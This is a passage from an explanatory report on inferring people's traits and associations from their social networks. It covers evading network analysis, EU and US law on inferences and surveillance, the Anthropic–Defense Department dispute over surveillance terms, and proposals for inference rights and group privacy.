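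Even persuading friends to be careful has limited value, as the Friendster results suggested. Suppose ten people have Ines's number, and each has an independent 20% chance of uploading their contacts to a platform. The chance that at least one does is 89%. If she persuades five of them never to upload theirs, the chance is still 67%.

Hiding a trait is even harder. Dropping ties to openly gay friends might lower a man's score in a model like the MIT students', but he would lose those friendships, and his Likes and posts would stay the same. He may also not know which ties reveal the trait, since friends of friends can reveal it even when his friends do not. Collective measures, such as private defaults for everyone, avoid these problems because they do not depend on each person knowing what to hide.

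### Dissidents and criminals

The same rules for hiding from network analysis work for a banned trade union and a drug ring. Waniek and colleagues wrote that their results could help activists hide and help security agencies understand how terrorists escape detection. Publishing the rules could also help terrorists, although organised criminals already use separate phones and keep senior members off the phone.

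Evasion is probably a better defence against mass surveillance than against a focused investigation. When investigating ten people, Zhou and colleagues' seeker needed only 100 reliable checks to repair much of the damage from evasion, and a police team could manage that many with witnesses and warrants. Covering the same share of pairs in the phone network would take about 600 million checks. A government searching a whole population would have to rely on the scores, which people can manipulate, while investigators with good reason to suspect a few people can look for other evidence.

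## What does the law say about facts inferred from connections?

European Union law generally treats an inference about an identifiable person as that person's data, and can give it the strongest protection available even if the inference is wrong. US federal law mainly limits how the government obtains records, and places few limits on what anyone may conclude from them.

### Is an inference personal data?

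The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information that relates to an identifiable person. In 2017 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled in *Nowak*, a case about an exam script, that this includes opinions and assessments. So if a platform guesses a user's politics from their friends, the guess is the user's personal data, even though the user supplied nothing. The platform needs a legal basis for making the guess, and the user can usually ask to see what was guessed.

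The GDPR also protects people who never joined a service. In 2021 Ireland's data protection regulator fined WhatsApp €225 million, partly because the company had not told non-users what it did with phone numbers from its users' address books. WhatsApp challenged the decision in court. The case was about the contact data that makes shadow profiles possible. The regulator did not find that WhatsApp had inferred anyone's traits.

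### When does a tie reveal something sensitive?

Article 9 of the GDPR bans processing certain sensitive data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The ban covers data "revealing" ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or union membership, and data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation.

In case C-184/20, *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija*, the Court decided in 2022 whether this includes facts that can only be inferred. Lithuania required people who received public funds to declare their interests, including those of a spouse or partner, and published the declarations online. According to Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*, the applicant had been penalised for not filing one. The declaration would not have stated his sexual orientation, but anyone who read his partner's name could probably have deduced it.

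The case was harder because Article 9 covers data "revealing" political opinions but data "concerning" sexual orientation. "Concerning" suggests a more direct link, so a friend list might have counted as sensitive if it gave away someone's politics but not if it gave away their orientation. According to the law firm Wiggin, the Court rejected this reading because it would protect some kinds of sensitive data less than others. It held that data likely to reveal sensitive information indirectly also gets Article 9's stronger protection.

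Later rulings have extended this principle:

- In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court held that it does not matter whether the revealed information is correct or whether the company was trying to obtain it. A straight man whom a model labels gay is therefore protected too.
- In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy are health data, even though the customer might be buying for someone else.
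- In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), it held that a man who had mentioned his homosexuality at a public event had not thereby allowed Meta to use other data about his orientation for advertising.

The facts of the last case are close to those of the MIT study. According to the judgment, the privacy campaigner Max Schrems had commissioned an analysis of his own Facebook friend list, and it indicated that he was gay. The Court did not rule on the friend list itself.

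The Court of Justice has also never said how probable an inference must be. A partner's name makes a person's orientation nearly certain, while a friend list may only raise the chance from 4% to 15%. If any increase were enough, almost every friend list would be sensitive data about somebody, and a platform would need an Article 9 exception just to store it. If only near-certainty were enough, the law would permit most of the inferences in the published studies, including those that could get someone attacked. In *Lindenapotheke*, the court ruled out a requirement of certainty but left open a wide range of possible thresholds.

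### Would the EU's reforms narrow this?

The European Commission came close to reversing the 2022 ruling. A leaked draft of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law, would have limited Article 9 to data that "directly reveals" a sensitive trait. The final proposal of November 2025 dropped this limit, according to Mondaq's *Digital Package on Simplification*. Anu Talus, who chairs the board of European data protection authorities, said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

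The proposal would still add two exceptions to Article 9. One covers biometric identity checks that the person controls. The other allows companies, under certain conditions, to process sensitive data while developing and operating AI systems. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objects that sensitive data could stay in an AI system if removing it would take disproportionate effort, which would weaken protection for both stated and inferred traits. This concern seems reasonable for GNNs and language models, because a trait that a model has learned to infer is not stored in one place where a company could delete it.

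The Commission's proposed change to the GDPR's definition of personal data could matter more for networks. Data would be personal only for an organisation that could reasonably identify the people in it. The Court had already moved towards this view in 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. If a platform replaced names with random numbers and gave the resulting network to an analytics company, the network might not be personal data in that company's hands. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a working paper, repeats the existing test, which takes account of all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone. As AI makes identification easier, more data should meet that test and count as personal, so the definition could widen again without a change in wording.

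In June 2026, when the proposal was still not law, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank with corporate members, argued for going further in *Simplification that Delivers* (2026). It said that an over-broad reading of sensitive data diverts compliance work from the risks that matter to people. This argument has some merit, because a shop that must treat every order as health data will probably protect none of it with much care. But the risk of an inference depends on who makes it and why, and a platform that only stores friend lists now can analyse them later. A narrower definition would have to deal with that change of use.

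### The AI Act's bans

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use people's biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. Biometric data comes from technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as a facial image. The ban does not cover inferring the same traits from a friend list, because a friend list is not biometric data.

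A second ban covers systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Profiling means automated processing that evaluates someone's personal characteristics, which would normally include scoring them by their ties. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

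| Use | Does one of these bans apply? |
|---|---|
| A company infers a man's orientation from a photograph of his face | Yes |
| A company infers it from his friend list | No, but the GDPR applies |
| Police score residents' risk of offending from their ties alone | Probably |
| Police rank possible missing ties between people they already have evidence against | Probably not |
| An army scores people as possible targets, as Lavender reportedly did | No, because the Act excludes military systems |

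The word "solely" leaves room for evasion. A police force could add one arrest record to a score based on ties and argue that the ban no longer applies, and courts would have to decide how much the extra fact must contribute. It is also unclear whether the ban covers a model that predicts group membership, since belonging to some terrorist organisations is itself a crime but belonging to most other groups is legal.

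A third ban, on social scoring, could apply to some uses of a friend list. It covers scores based on social behaviour or on "known, inferred or predicted" characteristics, if they lead to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting. Producing the score alone would not break this rule, but a city might break it by cutting someone's housing benefit because a model scored them poorly based on their friends.

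Police in the EU must also follow a separate data protection directive, which requires them, as far as possible, to distinguish suspects from victims, witnesses and the "contacts or associates" of suspects. This addresses the main danger of a link chart, that everyone on it starts to look like a suspect. The directive does not apply to national security work, where each country sets its own rules.

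### Membership lists in the United States

US constitutional law has protected membership lists since *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). Alabama was trying to expel the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil rights organisation, and a state court ordered it to hand over its members' names. When the NAACP refused, the court fined it $100,000. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the fine because forced disclosure would deter people from joining and Alabama had not shown a good enough reason for it. Members whose names had become public had lost jobs and faced threats.

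The protection has limits. In 1928 the Court upheld a New York law that made the Ku Klux Klan file its members' names, and in 1958 it said that case was different because of the Klan's violence. The Court applied the principle again in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), when it struck down California's requirement that charities disclose their major donors to the state.

Both modern rulings concern a government that orders a group to reveal its members. If Alabama could instead have bought phone location data and listed everyone who regularly attended NAACP meetings, it would have obtained much the same names. The members would have had as much to fear, but the NAACP would have had no order to refuse. A court might extend the 1958 reasoning to this case, since the deterrent effect is the same, but the Supreme Court has not done so.

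People who suspect such monitoring also struggle to challenge it in court. During the Vietnam War, the US Army kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, including civil rights activists and anti-war protesters, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. When some of them sued, the Supreme Court ruled in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) that they had to show a specific harm or the threat of one, and that feeling deterred by the programme's existence was not enough. Someone flagged by a secret model would rarely be able to show such harm or threat.

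### Phone and location records

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires a warrant for a search, but the Supreme Court has held that collecting records is not always a search. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), police asked a phone company to record the numbers a robbery suspect dialled from home. The Court held that this was not a search because he had voluntarily given the numbers to the company. This reasoning, the third-party doctrine, leaves records of who called whom with little constitutional protection. Federal law lets investigators obtain telephone connection records with a subpoena, which does not need a judge's approval.

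Location records now have much more protection. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that police need a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of location history. On 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, it held 6 to 3 that obtaining even about two hours of location data from Google was a search. Police had asked Google which phones were within 150 metres of a Virginia credit union when it was robbed. The Court left open whether the warrant in that case was valid, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026).

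*Chatrie* matters for network inference because finding out which phones were in one place can also show who was together. The government will now usually need a warrant to demand location data for inferring ties, but *Smith* still applies if it uses phone logs instead. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) notes that the Court saw "a world of difference" between dialled numbers and a full account of someone's movements. That difference may be small for a person with something to hide, since the numbers alone can reveal a lot.

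Justice Alito argued in dissent that the robbery suspect had no reasonable expectation of privacy, because the data covered a short time in a public place and he had chosen to share it with Google. The majority answered that people do not give up constitutional protection by using their phones in ordinary ways. This reasoning seems to apply to contact lists and messaging records too, and according to NC Criminal Law, the ruling casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital data. But so far the Court has extended protection only to location data.

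Congress has directly limited network analysis once. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, a 2015 law left the records with the phone companies and let the agency trace contacts no more than two steps from a number it had reason to suspect, down from three. If everyone has 50 contacts, the third step alone can add as many as 120,050 people. That programme has since ended, and the draft for ICE's ERO ONE programme has no such limit.

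### Buying the records instead

US agencies can often avoid these rules by buying data. Companies collect location and browsing records from apps and websites, and brokers sell them. Agencies argue that *Carpenter* applies only when the government forces a company to hand over records, not when it pays for them.

The *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed with a supporting brief by the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT, gives examples of federal agencies buying access to personal data. The Defense Intelligence Agency bought location data from phones in the United States and kept it in a separate database that staff could search with internal approval. The FBI and parts of the Department of Homeland Security bought access to a social media tool that could display a person's network, friends and followers. In both cases, an agency could start inferring ties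 between people without asking a judge.

The agencies have a serious argument that it would be odd if only the US government needed a warrant, when a private investigator, an advertiser or a foreign government can buy much of the same data. But the Constitution limits the government in particular because, unlike an advertiser, it can arrest people, deport them or put them on a watch list. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence itself acknowledged in 2022 that commercial data could be misused to pry into private lives.

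Congress has not yet closed the gap. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop agencies from buying certain data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. It passed the House in 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. According to Just Security, a similar bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, is still pending. A 2024 policy on commercial data leaves each agency to decide whether a dataset is sensitive, for example by judging whether it contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' information. In June 2026 the Trump administration withdrew the Biden administration's rules on AI in national security and replaced them with a memorandum that requires agencies to respect privacy law but does not explain how.

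Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the best-known foreign surveillance law, lets agencies require US companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. Agencies also collect the messages Americans exchange with those foreigners, so a tie to one of them is enough to bring an American into the database. The law lapsed on 12 June 2026, as Roll Call had expected in *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026), after the House failed to pass a short extension. Collection has continued because a special court approved it in March for a year, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

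In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes an effort to do this through the annual defence bill, although the new Democratic majority would probably want to reform the law first. Opponents want agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected data for an American's messages. The dispute was unsettled as of 18 November. A warrant requirement would make it harder to look up a particular American, but agencies could still collect the messages that show whom that person knows.

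### State laws on inferences

Some US states regulate inferences by companies more directly than federal law does. California's Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information if a business uses them to build a profile of someone's preferences, behaviour, attitudes or similar characteristics. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people have a right to know these inferences, even if the business drew them from public records, but that the business need not reveal its algorithm.

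Colorado's privacy rules generally require consent for sensitive inferences, a specific category that includes inferences about sexual orientation. Washington's health privacy law covers health information that a company derives from data unrelated to health.

These laws leave gaps for network data. California's right to deletion covers information that a business collected *from* the person, which would not normally include an address book that a friend uploaded. The state's list of sensitive information includes sexual orientation and union membership, but not political opinions. The laws cover businesses but not the federal agencies that may buy the profiles.

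### Limits set by AI developers

Developers sometimes forbid inferences that the law allows. For example, OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 barred customers from profiling people or inferring their sensitive attributes from their social behaviour. This is broader than the AI Act's ban, which is limited to biometric data. Enforcing such rules depends on the company noticing violations, and governments can negotiate their own terms.

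In 2026 those terms led to a public dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic's contract did not allow the department to use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that he supported the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence, but that the law had not caught up with what AI could do. He argued that the government could already buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life.

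The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the military had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he described as illegal (ClickOrlando, *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways*, 2026). Todd Blanche of the Justice Department wrote that operational control of the military belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

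The two sides could both be right about the law if they mean different things by "surveillance". Just Security reports that the Pentagon does not count its bulk purchases of commercial data as mass domestic surveillance. By that definition, a model could use purchased records to map the associations of millions of Americans without breaking the rule Parnell cited. Anthropic's restriction was meant to cover what the law leaves out, so the promise to act lawfully did not resolve the disagreement.

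After Anthropic refused the new terms, the department declared the company a supply chain risk and cancelled its contracts. Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company. She found unlawful retaliation, although the Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under a different law. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

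Neither case decides what surveillance the government may carry out. Lin wrote at an earlier stage that this was "not for this Court to answer in this litigation". The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, agrees and says the question belongs to Congress. That is a good argument against relying on developers in the long run, since nobody elected them and a customer can switch suppliers. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies for "lawful operational use". OpenAI, one of the eight, says its agreement bans mass domestic surveillance, but the ban depends on the same undefined term.

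A ban on domestic surveillance would also leave most of the world unprotected. In *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans*, Irion objects that such limits treat everyone outside the United States as a legitimate target. Neither side's version of the rule would have protected the people SKYNET scored in Pakistan.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who study law and ethics at Oxford, argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that data protection law focuses too much on collecting data and too little on what organisations conclude from it. They proposed a new right for high-risk inferences, which are hard to verify and either invade privacy or damage someone's reputation.

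Before drawing such an inference, an organisation would have to show that the data is an acceptable basis for it, that the inference is acceptable and relevant to the purpose, and that the data and method are statistically reliable. The person concerned could challenge the inference afterwards. An insurer that inferred a man's sexual orientation from his friends would probably fail the first requirement. A police force that ranked possible unrecorded ties among known suspects might meet the first two, but would then have to publish evidence of the ranking's precision rather than a high AUC.

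Existing law already gives people some protection against inferences made about them. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling on credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, which gives the person a right to contest it. The ruling helps someone whom a bank has refused a loan, but does much less for someone whom a platform has labelled without telling them, because a label may not lead to any decision.

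The reliability requirement creates two problems. First, a company would need to know many people's true sexual orientation to show how often its inferences about it are right, so the rule could encourage the company to collect more sensitive data. Second, accurate inferences can be more dangerous than inaccurate ones. A model that identified gay men with 95% precision would be a better tool for persecuting them than one with 15% precision. Wachter and Mittelstadt's first two requirements are meant to catch such cases, but someone has to decide which inferences are acceptable, and companies, regulators and the people concerned will often disagree.

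A similar rule in the United States might conflict with the First Amendment. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacy records for marketing, and suggested that creating and sharing information is speech. A company could argue that its inferences about customers are protected speech too. Rules on government inferences would avoid this problem, because the First Amendment protects people from the government.

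### Group privacy

Individual rights fit network inference badly. A man who discloses his orientation also exposes his friends, and none of them can withdraw his consent.

Some scholars want to protect groups as well as individuals. Mittelstadt argued in 2017 that groups created by algorithms, such as everyone a model places in one category, have privacy interests of their own that deserve formal protection. Their members may not know the group exists, so they cannot organise to defend themselves as trade union members can.

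This raises the question of who would exercise the right. Openly gay users may want a platform to show them events and support groups, while others want it to infer nothing, and neither side can speak for everyone. A formal group might use its right against its own members. A sect, for example, could stop a former member from disclosing who belongs to it. A right for all groups would also protect drug rings. To prevent that, a court would first have to decide which groups deserved the right, which might require revealing who was in them.

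Salomé Viljoen argues in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) that, because data about one person affects many others, democratic institutions should decide which uses to allow, instead of leaving it to each person's consent. This would avoid having to find a representative for every group, and a legislature could ban a harmful inference for everyone at once. It is a weaker safeguard for unpopular minorities, who may be outvoted. Alabama's elected government demanded the NAACP's membership list in 1956, and was stopped by a constitutional right that a majority could not easily remove.
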